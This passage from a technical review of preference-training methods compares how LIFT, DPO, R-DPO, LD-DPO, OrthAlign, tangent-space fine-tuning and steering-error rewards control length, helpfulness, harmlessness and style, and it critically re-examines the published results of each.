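| Llama 2 70B, LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 151 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 135 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, LIFT | 2.7% | 14.2% | 14.6% | 140 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 202 |
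| Llama 3 8B, LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 153 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27.0% | 143 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% | 161 |

LIFT made the models much better at keeping to a length limit. Most of the gain in win rate came from this, because LIFT and DPO models have similar win rates when their answers are within the limit, except for Llama 2 Chat. This comparison is rough, since the prompts on which a DPO model complied may have been easier. Still, there is no sign that learning to follow limits made the complying answers worse.

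The last two rows show that LIFT teaches the model to follow length limits, not just to write less. Its answers were 18 words longer on average than the DPO model's, yet fewer broke the limit. R-DPO shortened answers regardless of the request, and 45% were still too long. The researchers also cut the limits to as little as a tenth of their original size, which put most of them below 50 words, a range rare in the training data. On Llama 2 70B, the violation rate stayed below 10% with LIFT. It rose to almost 100% with plain DPO and rose similarly with R-DPO.

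Counting violations is a weak test, because any sufficiently short response passes. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help with handwriting in at most 20 words. The model replies in 12 words that it would be happy to help, but gives no advice. With a limit of 80 words, it gives several tips. The researchers did not train or test requests for a minimum length, the counterpart to DPA's positive angles.

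Varying the requested length limit also changed one LIFT model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which ranged from 23% to 29% even though this measure is supposed to correct for length. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very tight limit forces the model to leave out useful content.

Training on length limits could also have changed responses to prompts without one. On standard AlpacaEval prompts, the LIFT models' answers were longer than the DPO models' for two starting models and shorter for the other two, by 9 to 30 words. The length-controlled win rate rose for three of the four and fell from 23.3% to 20.5% for Llama 2 Chat. The largest change in length was on MT-Bench, where Llama 2 70B averaged 275 words with LIFT and 189 with DPO. Its score for mathematics, coding and reasoning fell from 5.30 to 4.77 out of 10, while its score for the other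 subjects rose from 8.74 to 9.21. The paper reports no overall loss of performance, which fits the total scores of 7.54 with LIFT and 7.45 with DPO. MT-Bench is small, so the split between subjects could be chance, but a nearly unchanged total doesn't rule out changes in length or in particular skills.

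## Can a policy be trained to change one attribute and leave the others alone?

A weight or word limit in the prompt specifies what the user wants, but it doesn't stop the policy from changing other attributes too. Developers try to prevent this during training by correcting the preference loss, keeping the parameter updates for different attributes apart, or reducing the reward when the policy changes attributes that weren't meant to change.

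### A length term inside DPO

A policy in DPO learns straight from preference pairs, so there are no separate scores to correct. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the correction into the loss instead. They start from the usual KL-penalised objective and charge the policy $\alpha$ for every token of a response, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens:

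$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The ideal policy has the same form as before, with the penalised reward in the exponent:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \alpha|y| + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

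The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise the length term works like an ODIN length head with a fixed slope: it accounts for part of the annotators' choices, and the policy's implicit reward accounts for the rest. As with a plain length penalty, the developer has to choose the slope, which is the same for every prompt.

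The length term changes how much each pair counts. At the start of training the implicit rewards are all zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the length term and $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair gets a weight of 0.35 if its chosen response is 60 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.65 if it is 60 tokens shorter.

Park and colleagues tested DPO with and without a length term in the loss on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and a set of Reddit summaries. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term kept answers much closer to the starting model's length.

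The length term had little effect on answer quality. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the chosen responses in the data. At the same KL strength, the length term raised the win rate slightly on conversations and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Strengthening the KL penalty can also shorten answers, but it also limits every other change to the policy. Policies with a weak KL penalty and a length term wrote answers as short as those from policies with the strongest KL penalty, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries.

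The length term also changed the course of training. On the conversations, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of the first pass over the data and then stopped improving. By that point, its answers had almost doubled in length. The length-regularised policy improved throughout two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO learns the easy preference for length first and then fails to learn harder ones.

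Park and colleagues also looked for remaining length bias in the implicit reward. On responses from the dataset, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and a strong length term made the correlation negative. On answers the policies generated, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68). They attribute this to a bias that appears only outside the training data, but some of the correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. It is a sum over tokens, and in text sampled from the policy the average token adds to it, because the policy tends to pick tokens whose probability training has raised. Longer answers would therefore have a higher implicit reward even if the policy had no preference for length.

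### A later test of the length term

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), who developed a competing method, ran the next test in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained six starting models on UltraFeedback pairs. Three were base models that they first fine-tuned on conversations, and three were chat versions from the models' own developers. The table compares ordinary DPO with the length-regularised version, R-DPO, using lengths and win rates from AlpacaEval 2.

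| Starting model | Tokens before | Tokens, DPO | Tokens, R-DPO | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, R-DPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, R-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 6.70 | 7.64 | 5.67 | 5.45 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 12.58 | 12.15 | 6.38 | 6.18 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 10.20 | 8.79 | 6.73 | 6.16 |
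| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 25.52 | 26.27 | 6.33 | 6.32 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 318 | 40.21 | 41.07 | 7.61 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 365 | 35.63 | 38.85 | 7.79 | 7.94 |

R-DPO always produced shorter answers than DPO, by 5% to 34%. It improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the six models but lowered the MT-Bench score for five. The language model that grades MT-Bench may mark short answers down, so the drop in score probably overstates the loss in quality.

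The losses were largest for the base models, whose answers became shorter than they had been before preference training. The likely cause is the penalty of $\alpha = 0.05$ that Liu and colleagues used for all six models. At that setting, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight below 1%, and one whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts above 99%. The model therefore learns little from pairs with much longer chosen responses. Liu and colleagues tried ten settings of their own method, so the comparison is weak evidence of how R-DPO would perform with careful tuning.

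Their method, LD-DPO, discounts the extra tokens of the longer response instead of adding a penalty. If the shorter response has $l_p$ tokens, the log-probability of a response with $l$ tokens becomes

$$\log\hat\pi(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{l_p}\log p_i + a\sum_{i=l_p+1}^{l}\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $a = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $a = 0$ ignores the extra tokens. LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate for all six models, and its answers were 8% to 38% shorter than DPO's. The best setting for the chat models was between 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra text altogether worked less well, which suggests that some of it was content that annotators valued.

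Liu and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that DPO is sensitive to length even when the data are not biased. A longer response has a lower probability, and the loss has a steeper slope for a response with a lower probability. But this argument depends on measuring the slope with respect to probability. Training works through log-probabilities, and the slope with respect to those is the same size for both responses. The longer response still contributes more tokens to each update, which may be why discounting them helps.

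Both papers measure only length and overall quality, so neither can show whether the corrected policies changed in formality, tone or other attributes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a length term may not help against other kinds of exploitation.

### Updates at right angles

A length term requires the developer to name and measure the unwanted attribute. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, try to protect whatever a policy has already learned by controlling where later training can change its weights. They train for one objective at a time:

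1. Train the policy for the first objective, such as harmlessness, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small update $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix. Here each update has rank 16, so it can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions.
2. Split the update into separate parts with a singular value decomposition, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each part responds to the input along $v_i$ and changes the output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The output directions are all at right angles to one another.
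3. Collect $k$ directions that the first update barely used as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and form the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$.
4. Train for the second objective, but multiply each gradient by $P$. This removes any change along the directions that matter most to the first update.
5. Limit the spectral norm of the new update, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, to a fixed value $\tau$.

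After $T$ updates, the norm of the layer's weights satisfies

$$\Big\lVert W + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta W_t\Big\rVert_2 \le \lVert W\rVert_2 + T\tau$$

so the most that the layer can amplify an input grows at most in proportion to the number of updates. This follows from the limit on each update and would hold whether or not the updates were orthogonal.

Orthogonal updates don't guarantee separate behaviour, for much the same reason that ODIN's orthogonal heads don't guarantee uncorrelated scores. Suppose a layer has two outputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that harmlessness training changes only $z_1$ while helpfulness training changes only $z_2$. If later layers make a refusal more likely as $z_1 - z_2$ rises, helpfulness training that increases $z_2$ will still make the policy refuse less often.

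Lin and colleagues offer a theorem to close this gap. They approximate a safety score $g$ by a quadratic function of the weights. If the score's gradient lies entirely in a protected subspace, and the new update $\Delta\theta$ lies entirely outside it, then

$$g(\theta + \Delta\theta) - g(\theta) \le \tfrac12\,\lambda_{k+1}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is the largest curvature outside the subspace. There are two problems with this. A higher $g$ means a safer model, so the theorem limits how much safety can rise, when the concern is that it might fall. A fall is impossible only because the proof assumes that the curvature is never negative, and near the top of a score that training has just raised, it normally would be. The theorem also protects the directions in which safety curves most, whereas the algorithm protects the largest directions of a weight update. These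 need not be the same.

### What the projection protected

The method's rule for choosing $k$ allows for some interference. A direction that the first update barely used can become important once the second update makes it large. Lin and colleagues therefore simulate this before the second round of training by raising the unused singular values to the average of the main ones and checking how far the reward on the first objective falls. They then pick the largest $k$ that keeps at least two-thirds of that reward.

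When they fixed $k$ by hand, harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26. All of these updates were orthogonal to the main directions of the first update, so the angle between the updates can't explain the difference. The number of directions open to the second update also matters.

Reversing the order of training is the clearest test of interference. Lin and colleagues measured harmlessness as the share of responses to harmful requests that Meta's Llama Guard 3 classified as harmless, and helpfulness as the win rate on AlpacaEval. These results are for Llama 3.

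| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 46.73 | 50.00 | 48.37 |
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.38 | 35.90 | 63.14 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46 | 77.23 | 57.85 |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness first | 88.07 | 71.12 | 79.59 |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness first | 92.69 | 61.87 | 77.27 |

Assuming OrthAlign's first stage matches the single-objective runs, adding helpfulness second lowered harmlessness by only 2.3 points, while adding harmlessness second lowered helpfulness by 15.4 points, more than half of what the first stage had gained. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to training order because the two orders have similar averages, but those averages hide the large loss in helpfulness, which the projection was supposed to protect.

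The projection still seems to help. When Lin and colleagues added it to ordinary DPO, harmlessness rose from 71.2% to 93.8% and helpfulness from 60.2% to 65.7%. Both scores also rose when they added it to two other methods, so at least some of the conflict in the original methods was avoidable. With truthfulness as a third objective, OrthAlign's average was 3.0 to 5.8 points above the best competing method's in each of four settings. But on Llama 3 with UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO scored slightly higher on truthfulness, at 67.0 against OrthAlign's 66.6.

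These results show a better compromise among the objectives that Lin and colleagues trained for. They don't show that training left other attributes unchanged, because none of the scores measures length, formality or anything else outside those objectives. For example, a policy could gain in helpfulness by writing longer answers, and the table wouldn't show the change in length.

### Adding updates in chosen proportions

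OrthAlign produces one policy with a fixed balance of objectives. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trains two separate updates, $\tau_{\text{help}}$ and $\tau_{\text{verb}}$, and lets the user combine them:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + w_1\,\tau_{\text{help}} + w_2\,\tau_{\text{verb}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model's weights, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the chosen proportions. Adding updates in this way can fail in an ordinary network, because the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Erdogan therefore replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights:

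$$f(x;\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta$$

The matrix $J(x)$ contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. Because $J(x)$ stays fixed during training, the combined effect of the two updates is exactly the sum of their separate effects. Apart from this approximation, training uses ordinary DPO. It took about 3.5 hours per objective on one processor, compared with 2.5 hours without it.

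When the effects of two updates add, their combined effect is predictable, but each update may still change more than one attribute. If the helpfulness update lengthens answers on its own, it will still lengthen them when added to the other update. The approximation leaves out only the extra interaction from combining the two updates.

Erdogan trained Llama 3.2 1B on 6,000 pairs for each attribute and treated lower verbosity as better. DPA's reward model then scored answers to 100 prompts. In the next table, the weight on the helpfulness update is always 1. The comparison method, plain DPO, adds together the updates from two ordinary DPO runs.

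| Weight on verbosity update | Helpfulness, tangent-space | Verbosity, tangent-space | Helpfulness, plain DPO | Verbosity, plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.83 | 55.11 | 51.30 | 49.54 |
| 1 | 56.59 | 59.67 | 50.87 | 50.07 |
| 2 | 55.77 | 51.74 | 39.21 | 24.39 |
| 3 | 51.66 | 37.12 | 33.32 | 12.00 |
| 5 | 44.68 | 20.57 | 33.07 | 9.95 |

Tangent-space training gave a better trade-off than plain DPO at low verbosity. With a weight of 4.5 on the verbosity update, it scored 46.56 for helpfulness and 24.28 for verbosity. Plain DPO had almost the same verbosity at a weight of 2, but its helpfulness was 7 points lower.

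However, the controls did not reliably change the attributes they were meant to control. Raising the weight on the verbosity update from 0 to 1 made answers wordier, and only larger weights shortened them. The verbosity update alone also gave a higher helpfulness score (56.66) than the helpfulness update alone.

Orthogonal weight updates do not explain the better trade-off either. In most layers, the two updates were nearly orthogonal under both methods, as unrelated directions in a very large space usually are. Tangent-space training brought the angle slightly closer to 90 degrees, but plain DPO's helpfulness collapsed at large weights despite its nearly orthogonal updates.

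As a second measure of interference, Erdogan checked each policy's accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often it gave the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token. Adding half of the verbosity update cut plain DPO's accuracy on helpfulness pairs from 0.80 to 0.41, while the tangent-space method's accuracy stayed close to 0.79. At that weight, though, the helpfulness scores of plain DPO's written answers hardly changed. On verbosity pairs, both methods were less accurate than guessing (below 0.5) at every setting, so by this measure neither learned the verbosity preference.

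The reward scores are also unstable. Plain DPO with weights of 1 and 0 scored 31.50 for helpfulness in one series of tests, 50.54 in another and 51.30 in a third. Tangent-space scores for weights of 1 and 1 differed by almost 5 points between two series. The models always picked the most likely next token, so repeated tests should have agreed closely. Plain DPO also has identical pairs of scores for two settings, which suggests a labelling mistake. The 7-point advantage at low verbosity may be real, but the test needs to be repeated with more prompts and a larger model.

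### Charging for off-target movement

Separating the weights doesn't guarantee that a policy will change one attribute and leave the others alone, so a more direct approach is to reward it for doing so. Chang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. The training set had 3,072 requests, each to rewrite one of 384 source texts. Each request named one attribute to change, and the other was supposed to stay the same.

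The reward was the negative square of the steering error, the distance between the text the policy wrote and the one the user asked for. For a request to change only reading difficulty, this is

$$-\big(\text{error in reading difficulty}\big)^2 - \big(\text{change in formality}\big)^2$$

An unrequested change of 0.2 in formality therefore carries the same penalty as missing the reading difficulty target by 0.2. Chang and colleagues also gave more weight to rare kinds of request so common ones would not dominate training.

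They then tested the policy on 1,024 new requests and repeated the training with rewards based on only one part of the error. Miscalibration is again the error along the requested direction, and orthogonality is the share of the movement that is off-target. Lower values are better in every column.

| Policy | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
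| Before training, best of 128 responses | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error reduced that error by 60%, from 0.300 to 0.119. Nearly all of the improvement came from following the request more accurately, since the off-target share rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Chang and colleagues report an off-target share of 0.121 for the trained policy in their text, which would be an improvement, but their table gives that figure for the best of 128 responses from the untrained model.

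Rewarding low orthogonality alone nearly eliminated off-target movement, but it made the policy useless for its task. The policy's miscalibration averaged 1.463, which is worse than the 1 it would have scored by leaving the text unchanged. The reward allows this because a policy can move the target attribute much too far, or in the opposite direction, and still earn a perfect score.

By contrast, rewarding only low miscalibration more than doubled the off-target share, to 0.366, because the reward did not penalise changes in the other attribute. Miscalibration was also worse than under the full reward. Chang and colleagues suspect that the policy overfits when many different outcomes earn the same reward. Penalising off-target movement did not compromise the requested change here, and the full reward gave the best total error and miscalibration.

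### How copying flatters the untrained model

The untrained model's orthogonality score of 0.147 looks better than it should, because it includes the 135 word-for-word copies mentioned in the second section, which have no off-target movement. If each copy counts as zero, the average over the other 889 responses is

$$0.147 \times \frac{1024}{889} = 0.169$$

The trained policy never copied the source, so 0.169 is the fairer figure to compare with its off-target share of 0.160. By that comparison, training left the share about the same or reduced it slightly.

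Chang and colleagues also measured how much each rewrite overlapped with its source using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences that reaches 1 for identical texts. The average was 0.864 before training, so the untrained model usually made only light edits. After training, it fell to 0.529.

The orthogonality score is a share, so it doesn't show how large the off-target changes are. If 16% of the movement is off-target, a text that moves by 0.05 has an off-target change of 0.008, while one that moves by 0.30 has an off-target change of 0.048. The trained policy makes larger changes, so its off-target changes could be larger even with the same share. The steering error limits their average to at most 0.119.

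### Did training separate difficulty from formality?

Chang and colleagues also gave the policies requests to change both attributes, a kind of request the policies had not seen in training. Some requests followed the usual correlation, such as harder and more formal, and others went against it, such as harder and less formal. The table gives the average orthogonality for each kind.

| Request | Before training | Best of 128 responses | After training |
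|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Size of the gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

The gap closed mainly because the policy got worse on the easier, correlated requests, although the paper takes the gap's disappearance as evidence of disentanglement. The off-target share rose by 0.106 on correlated requests, which accounts for about 89% of the change in the gap, and fell by only 0.013 on anti-correlated ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, the average off-target share rose from 0.273 to 0.320.

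The policy may still have become less entangled. If a model tends to raise formality along with difficulty, that habit helps when the user wants both. Training on single-attribute requests teaches the model to hold the other attribute still, so it loses this advantage. When it then changes the two attributes in the wrong proportions, the error counts as off-target movement. The disappearance of the gap is consistent with a weaker link between the two attributes, but the policy did not learn to move them together in the requested proportions.

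The reward covered only reading difficulty and formality, so it did not penalize this policy for changing length or vocabulary. The policy could, for instance, meet a request for easier text by splitting sentences or dropping details. It has more opportunity to make such changes than the untrained model had, because it rewrites its sources much more heavily.
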